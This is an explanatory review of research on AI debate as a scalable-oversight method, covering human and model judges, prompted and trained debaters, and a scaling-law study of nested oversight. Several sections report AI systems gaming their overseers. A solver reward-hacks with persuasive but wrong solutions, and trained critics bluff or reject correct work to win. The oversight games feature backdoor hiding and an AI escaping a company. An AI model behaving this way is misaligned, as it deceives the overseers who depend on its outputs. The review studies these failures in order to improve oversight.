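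Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy, but voting looked more promising. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the final figure to 65.3%. The analysis needed no new sessions, but each verdict takes three people instead of one.

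### Model judges without assigned beliefs

The researchers first tested the models without telling them what to believe. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts of changed answers, which are available for people and the five proprietary models.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
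| People (plain debate) | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 | – | – |
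| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 | – | – |

The debates raised people's accuracy but not that of most models. However, the proprietary models started at 85% or higher, so they had few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about the same share of its right answers as people did. GPT-4o corrected nearly as large a share of its errors as people did and lost a smaller share of its right answers, yet its accuracy fell slightly. A group that started at 41.3% and changed its answers at GPT-4o's rates would have gained 15 points.

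These rates are rough because each proprietary model began with only 14 to 30 wrong answers, and each debate appears twice, once in each order. The questions that GPT-5.2 gets wrong may also differ in kind from those a layperson gets wrong. Even so, the results for four of the five proprietary models are consistent with debate helping them about as much as it helped people. Sonnet 4 is the most likely exception.

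The three open-weight models all got worse despite having plenty of room to improve, so a high starting score cannot explain their results. For two of them, accuracy depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that always chose the first argument would score 50% across both orders, and Gemma ended up close to that. An experimenter who used only one order could have reported that debate helped Llama or that it greatly reduced Llama's accuracy, depending on the order chosen.

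After the debate, all five proprietary models were more accurate than people. Most of this advantage came from what they already knew, so it is weak evidence of how they would judge questions to which they don't know the answer, which are the cases that matter for scalable oversight. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap between judge and debater was narrow for these models, so calling GPT-5.2 a "weaker" judge of Opus 4.5 overstates the difference.

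### Judges told what to believe

To lower the models' starting accuracy, the researchers gave each one a general belief in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Half the judgments started from the true belief and half from the false one. The proprietary models' accuracy before the debate was then between 50% and 54%, similar to that of most of the human groups.

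Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9.9 points and GPT-4o's by 7.1. Both gains were significant and close to the ten points that people gained in the combined data. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4. The paper's title is too broad, because some models did correct their judgments.

A model told to hold a false belief probably does not resemble a person who holds one, though. People's general beliefs matched their answers to the specific question 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models. People with a false general belief were right on 20% of questions before the plain debate and 44% afterwards, while GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%.

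The prompts may have caused some of this. They told the models to answer "authentically" from the assigned belief and not to rely on general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish following that instruction from failing to learn from the debate.

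With the open-weight models, the researchers could also alter internal activations to push a model towards a belief, but this did not solve the problem. The three models lost an average of 8 to 11 points after a debate, whichever method the researchers used to instil the beliefs.

Using several models instead of one brought little improvement. When copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Discussion did help a panel of seven judges built from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so it is unclear what caused the gain.

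### COVID-19 claims before people and imitations of them

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. In it, 68 people judged 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o acted as debater and consultant. It had web sources that the judges could not open, and the judges could question it between rounds.

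Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each format had 448 sessions, far more than any of Carro and colleagues' human conditions, but each person judged several claims, so the sessions were not independent. The consultancy sessions came first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point advantage could therefore come from better and more practised judges.

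The abstract reports a 15.2-point improvement for judges with mainstream views, which is the difference between their final scores in debate and in consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The rest of the difference comes from consultancy, where mainstream judges lost seven points. Mainstream judges who started out right gave in 60% of the time when a consultant argued against them.

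The study is also a weaker test of correcting false beliefs than it appears. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right on 64% of claims and sceptical judges on 62%, so their broad views about the pandemic hardly affected their answers.

Rahman and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to judge as the real participants would, giving it their demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. These imitations were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a profile scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.7%, about the same as people. All of these model judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

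Similar accuracy does not mean similar verdicts. When GPT-4o without a profile judged the same debates as the human participants, it agreed with them 67.9% of the time. Rahman and colleagues compare this with 50%, but two unrelated judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of claims. Correcting for that, as Goel and colleagues did for models that share errors, gives

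κ = (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24.

With the profiles, agreement was 66.1%, and κ fell to about 0.13 because a more accurate judge should agree with people more often anyway. The profiles made GPT-4o a better judge but not a better imitation of the people they described. Some of the mismatch is ordinary variation, since two people would not always agree either.

Both teams gave models beliefs by prompt, but Carro and colleagues' prompts had the opposite effect on accuracy, lowering it from around 85% or more to about 50%. The false beliefs in their prompts pointed directly to the wrong answer, whereas a profile that mentions doubts about masks has little bearing on, for example, whether men produce more antibodies than women.

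### What this means for experiments with only model judges

A model-only experiment is a sound test if the developer intends to use that same model as the judge, but it is much less informative about human supervisors. In Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy on the same debates rose or fell depending on the model, so a result from one model judge is a poor predictor of how people would do. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy for both models and people, so a comparison between formats may carry over to people better than the size of a gain. But Sonnet 4, the only model that Carro and colleagues tested in both formats, showed no significant difference between them.

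A researcher can detect some of the problems at little cost by measuring the judge's unaided accuracy, showing every debate in both orders, using judges from several developers, and counting wrong answers that became right separately from right answers that became wrong. Learning how people would respond still takes at least a small human sample.

Such a sample is affordable. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes, and they paid roughly $16 an hour for their screening survey. At that rate, having 385 people judge one debate each, enough to detect a ten-point difference, would cost about $1,130 per condition before platform fees. Screening for people with particular beliefs costs extra, and Rahman and colleagues spent $1,973 to screen 650 candidates.

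## Debates between models that are prompted but not trained

Using models for every role in a debate removes the cost of recruitment and wages, and leaving the models untrained removes most of the remaining cost. Many judges can also share one debate transcript, as long as none of them asks questions. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,152 questions in 2024 and made 5 million model calls. One three-round debate on each question would take 6,912 calls for the statements, and verdicts from four judge models would add 4,608. The total of 11,520 is less than a quarter of 1% of the calls they made, so a much smaller group could afford a basic version of the experiment.

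### Google DeepMind's nine tasks

Earlier debates between language models had mostly used QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues wanted tasks on which the judge and debaters also differ in skill. They took existing multiple-choice datasets, kept the right answer and one random wrong answer to each question, and sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks.

In three tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot see. These are QuALITY, BoolQ (which has short articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that comes with an article explaining the answer. The debaters quote from the article, and a tool confirms that each quotation is genuine. In five other tasks, the judge sees the same material as the debaters. These cover college-level general knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness on misleading questions (TruthfulQA), formal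 logic (PrOntoQA), mathematics (GSM8KQA) and GPQA without the article. The ninth task, MMMU, combines text with images. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was both judge and debater on that task, and the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the article was hidden from judges, they also did better after a debate than without help, though no better than a judge who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage over answering alone, or none. Changing the number of turns, using best-of-N, showing the judge worked examples and letting it reason before answering all made little difference, so the weak result does not seem to come from a particular choice of settings.

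Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers' fine-tuning favours direct answers. Users mostly ask questions, and developers test models with questions, so models get much less practice at weighing two opposed arguments. The researchers could have tested this by fine-tuning the judges on debates, but they left that to later work. They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became stronger, though by less than in earlier studies. As of 2024, prompted debate helped judges who lacked a document, but there was little evidence that it helped judges who lacked skill.

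### When the model chooses its own answer

The consultants and debaters in these comparisons had to defend assigned answers, but a model in training chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own and the other must argue against it.

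In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge followed the model's choice slightly less often than in open consultancy when the choice was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

An invented example shows why this matters for training. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a consultancy judge approves 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge approves 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 20% of the approved answers are wrong. That is the same as the model's own error rate, so the judge's approval gives no information about whether an answer is right. A debate judge that approves 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones would approve 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which lowers the share of wrong answers to 15%. The debate judge's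 overall accuracy is only slightly higher, at 76% compared with 74%, but training on its verdicts would reinforce a third fewer mistakes.

### Five pairs on code and logic puzzles

In May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal extended the open format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research. The funder Coefficient Giving supported the project, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, provided API credits. Elasky and Nakasako had already tested seven formats on two model families in a February 2026 post, *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*. They let participants choose their positions because they did not want to train models to argue for answers the models judge to be wrong.

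In the May study, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then write speeches simultaneously in each round, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, with test cases to check each program, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the output grid exactly. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. For one class of answers, say the correct ones,

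F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones. They preferred it to accuracy because a judge who approves everything can look good when most answers are right. If 60% of the solutions are correct, that judge is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

Macro-F1 can also mislead, because a judge that flips a coin on the same solutions scores about 0.495 despite knowing no more than a judge that approves everything. A format that only made judges less likely to approve solutions could therefore raise macro-F1 by as much as 12 points.

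| Task | Debater, with its solve rate | Judge, with its solve rate | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (p = .23) |
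| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (p = .93) |

The gains in the first three rows appear to be real improvements in judgment. The rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. A judge who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more right solutions too. Approving a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces bad work. An earlier account of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compares this to paying an expert according to how good an answer looks to a non-expert, which rewards the expert for being persuasive.

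The size of the gain is less certain. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pair's consultancy score rose, its debate score hardly changed, and the gain fell by half. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for that pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains could shrink too. In preliminary runs on the coding problems, they also added a second independent consultant to bring consultancy's compute use closer to debate's. They report that this did not close the gap.

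### The critic-judge condition

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

For the first part, they subtracted the judge's macro-F1 from the critic's. The difference was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points for Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, so neither critic had useful information that its judge lacked. A more obvious measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, was positive for all five pairs and so did not distinguish between them.

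For the second part, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the solution itself. On the coding problems, they sampled about 40 transcripts per pair and format. Judges in the three pairs that gained worked through the solution in 88% to 100% of consultancies and 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges did so less often once another model had offered an opinion. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 67% to 53%. When the critic gave only its opening, their rates dropped to 16% and 25%.

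Qwen3.5-35B belongs to both Qwen pairs. It judged better with critiques from the 122-billion-parameter model, but its own critiques did not improve Qwen3-4B's judging. A group with hardware only for the smaller pair would have found no effect and might have concluded that debate does not work on code.

Choosing two models by benchmark score does not ensure that one can help the other judge programs. The solve rates of the smaller pair, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, differ by 13.2 points, compared with 8.5 points for the pair that gained from debate. Yet Qwen3-4B could tell right programs from wrong ones about as well as Qwen3.5-35B, which was supposed to help it. A null result from such a pair is weak evidence against debate, because the helper was no better at judging the programs. A small model is not always the cause of such a result, since the critic in the gpt-oss pair has about as many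 parameters as the largest Qwen model.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A property unrelated to debate that ranked the five pairs at random would still put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. Both unsuccessful pairs failed both parts of the condition, so the data cannot show whether each part is necessary. The critics with a large advantage were mostly the frontier models on the puzzles, which were much harder for their judges than the coding problems were, so the condition may partly reflect general capability.

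It is also close to true by definition, because a judge should improve if it takes good account of a critic more reliable than itself. Elasky and colleagues add a measurement that a researcher can make beforehand, and they recommend making it on the intended tasks before using debate to produce rewards. The measurement requires a sample of tasks with known answers, but research plans and experimental designs, for which they eventually want to use debate, rarely have known answers.

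A harder problem is that the judges may have exercised little judgment of their own. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after a critique was within three points of the critic's, so judges who copied the critic's verdict would have scored about the same. The transcript reviews suggest that the judges did check the solutions, but on balance the checking corrected few of the critic's mistakes. Relying on the critic is harmless if the critic is honest, and this critic had no reason to be dishonest, because it was free to agree with the proposer and no training rewarded it for misleading the judge. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, a judge has to cope with a debater who wins by deceiving. The May study shows the more modest result that a weak judge can use a stronger model's honest opinion.

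Each pair also came from a single developer. *CritICL* found that weak and strong models of one family tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, so these critics may have overlooked errors their judges were also likely to miss. A critic from another developer might raise objections the judge would not have thought of, or might be harder for the judge to follow.

Letting the judge check claims may not always help, either. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a researcher working alone set an honest debater against a dishonest one, used models of different sizes as judge and debaters, and controlled how much less the judge knew than the debaters. The finding that limited checking can hurt is a reason to test different amounts of it before assuming that more is better. Because one person ran the study, it also shows how little a prompted debate experiment can require.

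### One critique instead of several rounds

Elasky and colleagues then removed the speeches, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairs that gained, this worked as well as a full debate, and the two formats led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions. An answer, a critique and a verdict take three model calls, and each round of speeches from both sides adds two more. The shorter format seems to be enough for labelling answers. The study did not test whether the extra rounds are useful for training a debater.

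Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of turns hardly mattered. This result fits less well with the theory behind debate. In the example of counting primes, each round narrows the dispute and the judge can settle it only after the last one, so early rounds alone would be useless. If later rounds change almost no verdicts in an experiment, the debaters are probably not narrowing their disagreement this way, and the benefit comes from the first objection.

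One possible reason is that the debaters argue in ordinary prose and may give any answer they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. Theoretical work has moved towards stricter rules. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. Their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, addresses persuasive arguments that the judge can hardly evaluate. Elasky and colleagues used neither protocol, so their results provide little evidence about whether either would work.

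The debates did have one unplanned use, which was to reveal flaws in BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Elasky and colleagues noticed debaters pointing out places where a problem's description and its tests disagreed, so they audited those cases and built a corrected version. This matters to a group that depends on free answer keys, because a faulty key can mark a judge's correct answer as wrong.

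### Extrapolating to a wider gap

The judges in these studies were at most a few years behind the models they judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the gap is wider. The four researchers, all at MIT, ran prompted games between 14 language models, mostly between February and April 2025. They paid for access to the models instead of training any.

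Each game has an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to defeat the oversight. In debate, the Guard is the judge and wins if it picks the right answer. The other games are Mafia (five villagers try to identify one hidden killer), a search for a backdoor in a program, and a role-played scenario in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

Every model played both roles against every other, apart from a few that refused or were no longer available. Engels and colleagues then gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

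P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's. A Guard with the same rating as Houdini has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The fitted ratings are the ones that best reproduce all the observed win rates.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against general ability, which they measured by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two models. They expected the curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once the model plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game confirmed this. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16, so once a model has found that strategy, more general ability does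 not help it.

In debates on TruthfulQA, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better or worse at defeating a given judge. This makes sense if the same model argues both sides, since the honest and dishonest sides improve together. QuALITY and PrOntoQA showed similar trends, while on BoolQ the performance of both judges and debaters mostly did not change with model strength. The backdoor game was less encouraging, because Houdini's rating rose faster than the Guard's. Stronger models were no better at hiding their backdoors, but they more often produced ones that worked.

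Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. If a Guard must oversee a model 400 points above it in general ability, and the two are evenly matched in the game, one step succeeds half the time. If each rating rises by one point for every point of general ability, adding a model halfway between them gives the Guard a 200-point advantage in the game over the middle model, which has the same advantage over the target. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 0.76² ≈ 58% of the time. A third step would lower the total slightly, to 56%, because there is one more chance to fail.

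With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario. The rates fell as the gap widened. Debate looks far better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The 51.7% is barely better than guessing if it came from one step, but if it came from two, each step succeeded about 72% of the time, which would be a more useful result.

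These percentages assume, among other things, that the fitted lines continue outside the data. The Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues also assumed that no game would level off as models improved, although under their own theory games eventually do. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because the true rates are lower if the Guard stops improving first and higher if Houdini does.

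Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent. Since models share many mistakes, a deception that fools the first overseer may well fool the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence could make errors compound or cancel. Another assumption, which receives less attention, is that a model can be trusted as an overseer because its own overseer won a game against it. In debate, winning means giving the right answer to one question, for instance about a common misconception, which does not make the debater safe to put in charge of a stronger model.

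The measurements behind the lines are also limited. The debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. Thirteen models make 169 combinations of judge and debater, but all of them faced the same questions, so any peculiarity in those questions affects every rating. Chatbot Arena scores reflect what people like in a reply as well as how capable a model is.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the same calculation in more realistic settings could estimate the probability of losing control of a powerful AI. For the games they ran, the trends within the measured range are more informative than the success rates extrapolated beyond it, especially the finding that better judges help in debate and better debaters do no harm. Their opponents were ordinary models prompted to deceive. They considered fine-tuning models to behave adversarially, which would have been more realistic, but many of the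 models were proprietary and outside researchers could not train them.

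## Training debaters: Google DeepMind's Gemini runs and smaller open-model runs

Prompted debates show how well a judge performs against debaters that have never adapted to it. In training, debaters learn what wins over thousands of attempts, which may be making better arguments or exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Several groups trained debaters between 2024 and 2026, on very different budgets. One run with an open-weight model cost about $250, while Google DeepMind trained a commercial-class Gemini model and published no cost.

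### An open Llama model at New York University

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael got the first clearly positive result, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, as in NYU's human debates, and trained the open-weight Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers.

The model first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier experiments, 564 of them from NYU's human debates. It then learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs and is easier to set up than reinforcement learning. To produce the pairs, the model debated a copy of itself, and one side wrote two versions of its speech at each of its two turns. Each debate split into two branches and then four, giving one pair of speeches at the first turn and two at the second. The researchers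 ran two rounds of data collection, each covering both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs and took about 10,000 verdicts per round.

Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech beat the other. The NYU team also used the margin, and trained the model towards this probability that the first speech is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's side after each version. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 0.80, while 0.52 and 0.50 give 0.53, so a near-tie has little influence on training.

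The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API on 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts, because the untuned model agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

After DPO, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. A consultant trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

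| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The speakers can answer each other only in the debate, and that accounts for two points of the nine-point advantage. Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides, which fits poorly with the theory that debate works because an opponent exposes false claims.

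There is better evidence that having an opponent improved what the model learned. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as it had before, while the consultant quoted less. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, apparently because they had learned more that was specific to the trained judge.

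The project was feasible for a university. The researchers trained only low-rank adapters, NYU and the research centre Constellation donated computing power, and OpenAI gave API credits. Ethan Elasky and his co-authors later built the software for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* on the NYU team's published code.

The judge's only disadvantage was not having a document, and the debaters argued for answers they had not chosen. The experiment could show that training made debates more informative, but not that it made a model's own answers more accurate.

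### One Gemini model as solver and critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model writes a solution as the solver and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. It reasons privately before writing in either role.

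Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers kept this judge frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each attempt. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. Six favorable verdicts give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline has no critic, but the solver is still rewarded for convincing the judge. To estimate the best achievable result, the researchers replaced the judge with the answer key. In the baseline and debate runs, they used correct answers only to measure the results.

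The baseline clearly showed reward hacking. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell as it learned to write persuasive but wrong solutions. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

To track the judge's reliability, the DeepMind team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

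MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.78 and the MCC is 0.44. If the judge later accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.20, although the solver is no better at mathematics.

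With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer would use an AI judge mainly where no answer key exists, and so couldn't see accuracy start to fall or know when to stop training. A post by the same team, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests.

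### Where the 45% comes from

DeepMind also reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured by the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge after a critique | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.30% | 1 |

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

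This PGR is not comparable with those from weak-to-strong experiments, because Burns and colleagues measured gains from the weak supervisor's own score. The equivalent here is the judge's 66.7%, which gives a PGR of 0.56 for the baseline and 0.76 for debate. Training on the judge's verdicts alone therefore closed more than half the gap at its best point, and adding the critic closed another fifth of the gap.

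The published intervals imply that the two-point gain is also uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so the PGR could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the true range wider. The ceiling comes from a single run.

However, comparing peaks favors the baseline. A developer would need to know the correct answers to stop training at the baseline's peak, and training for longer would produce a worse model. Debate's advantage is larger late in training, which is the stronger reason to take the result seriously.

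### Why debate training costs more

Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. Only about half of each batch trains the solver, since the other half trains the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable while both roles were changing.

If the solver's progress were proportional to both its share of the batch and the learning rate, debate would need eight times as many steps. Eight is probably too high, because a smaller batch mainly makes each update noisier. The DeepMind researchers report progress as a percentage of a full run (debate's accuracy levels off at around 40%), so the true ratio is unknown.

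Each attempt also takes more compute. The baseline needs one solution and eight verdicts, and debate adds a critique. The critique is short, but the critic's private reasoning may be as long as the solver's. Using one set of parameters for both roles halves the memory that separate models would need, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* does not give a compute total in its main text or technical appendices. The eight runs behind the 45% figure account for only part of the compute, since the team ran many others to test weaker judges, different prompts and alternatives to debate. Outsiders cannot measure the total by repeating the experiment, because the problems and the training algorithm are private.

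### Weaker judges and smaller datasets

In one set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. A critique then helped less than before, but letting the solver rebut it raised accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate under the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the researchers had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

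Elasky and colleagues had found that extra rounds hardly changed the verdicts with untrained debaters. DeepMind's result suggests that such a null result may not hold when debaters are trained, at least if the judge cannot solve the problems itself.

Another set of runs used only 20% of the training problems. The models learned faster but did worse on new problems. The drop was much larger for the model trained on correct answers than for the one trained to convince the judge. DeepMind attributes this to a judge's weaknesses being much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A group that saves money by using fewer problems should therefore expect its model to exploit the judge sooner.

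The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. It stopped following this instruction about 20% of the way through a training run, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and it provides little evidence about a model that has learned to deceive in training.

Incentives also overrode good instructions. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did so by the end.

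### A Qwen critic that exploited its judge

A concurrent experiment with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a similar design and a more troubling result. The task was the harder part of MATH, an older collection of competition problems, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. A run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost an estimated $250 on a hosted training service.

The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those of a solver trained on the judge's verdicts alone and one trained on correct answers. But the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

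The two results are compatible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones would be very poor, but correct attempts would still receive more reward on average, so the solver would learn to be correct. However, this difference may disappear as the critic improves.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference between its result and the Qwen team's to the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they were easy to judge. DeepMind's researchers think this is why the Qwen team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

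This explanation is partly convincing. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic can win honestly in only 5% of debates and has to mislead the judge to win more. In DeepMind's runs, about a quarter of solutions were still wrong at the peak, so a critic could win more debates honestly. Some of the Qwen solver's improvement may also have come from learning to fit its reasoning into the space allowed rather than from getting better at mathematics.

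Easy problems cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic exploited the judge on hard problems when the researchers let it write at any length. In those preliminary runs, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, even though nobody had shortened the model's reasoning. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. The Qwen critic had up to 768 tokens, or roughly 570 words.

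DeepMind's runs and the Qwen experiment both suggest that the judge's ability matters as well as the length of the critique. In DeepMind's runs with the weakened judge, a critic under a word limit still relied on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. In the Qwen experiment, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with a stronger judge made the decline slower and less severe.

The order of speeches probably matters less. The Qwen critic always spoke last, but so did DeepMind's critic in the main experiment.

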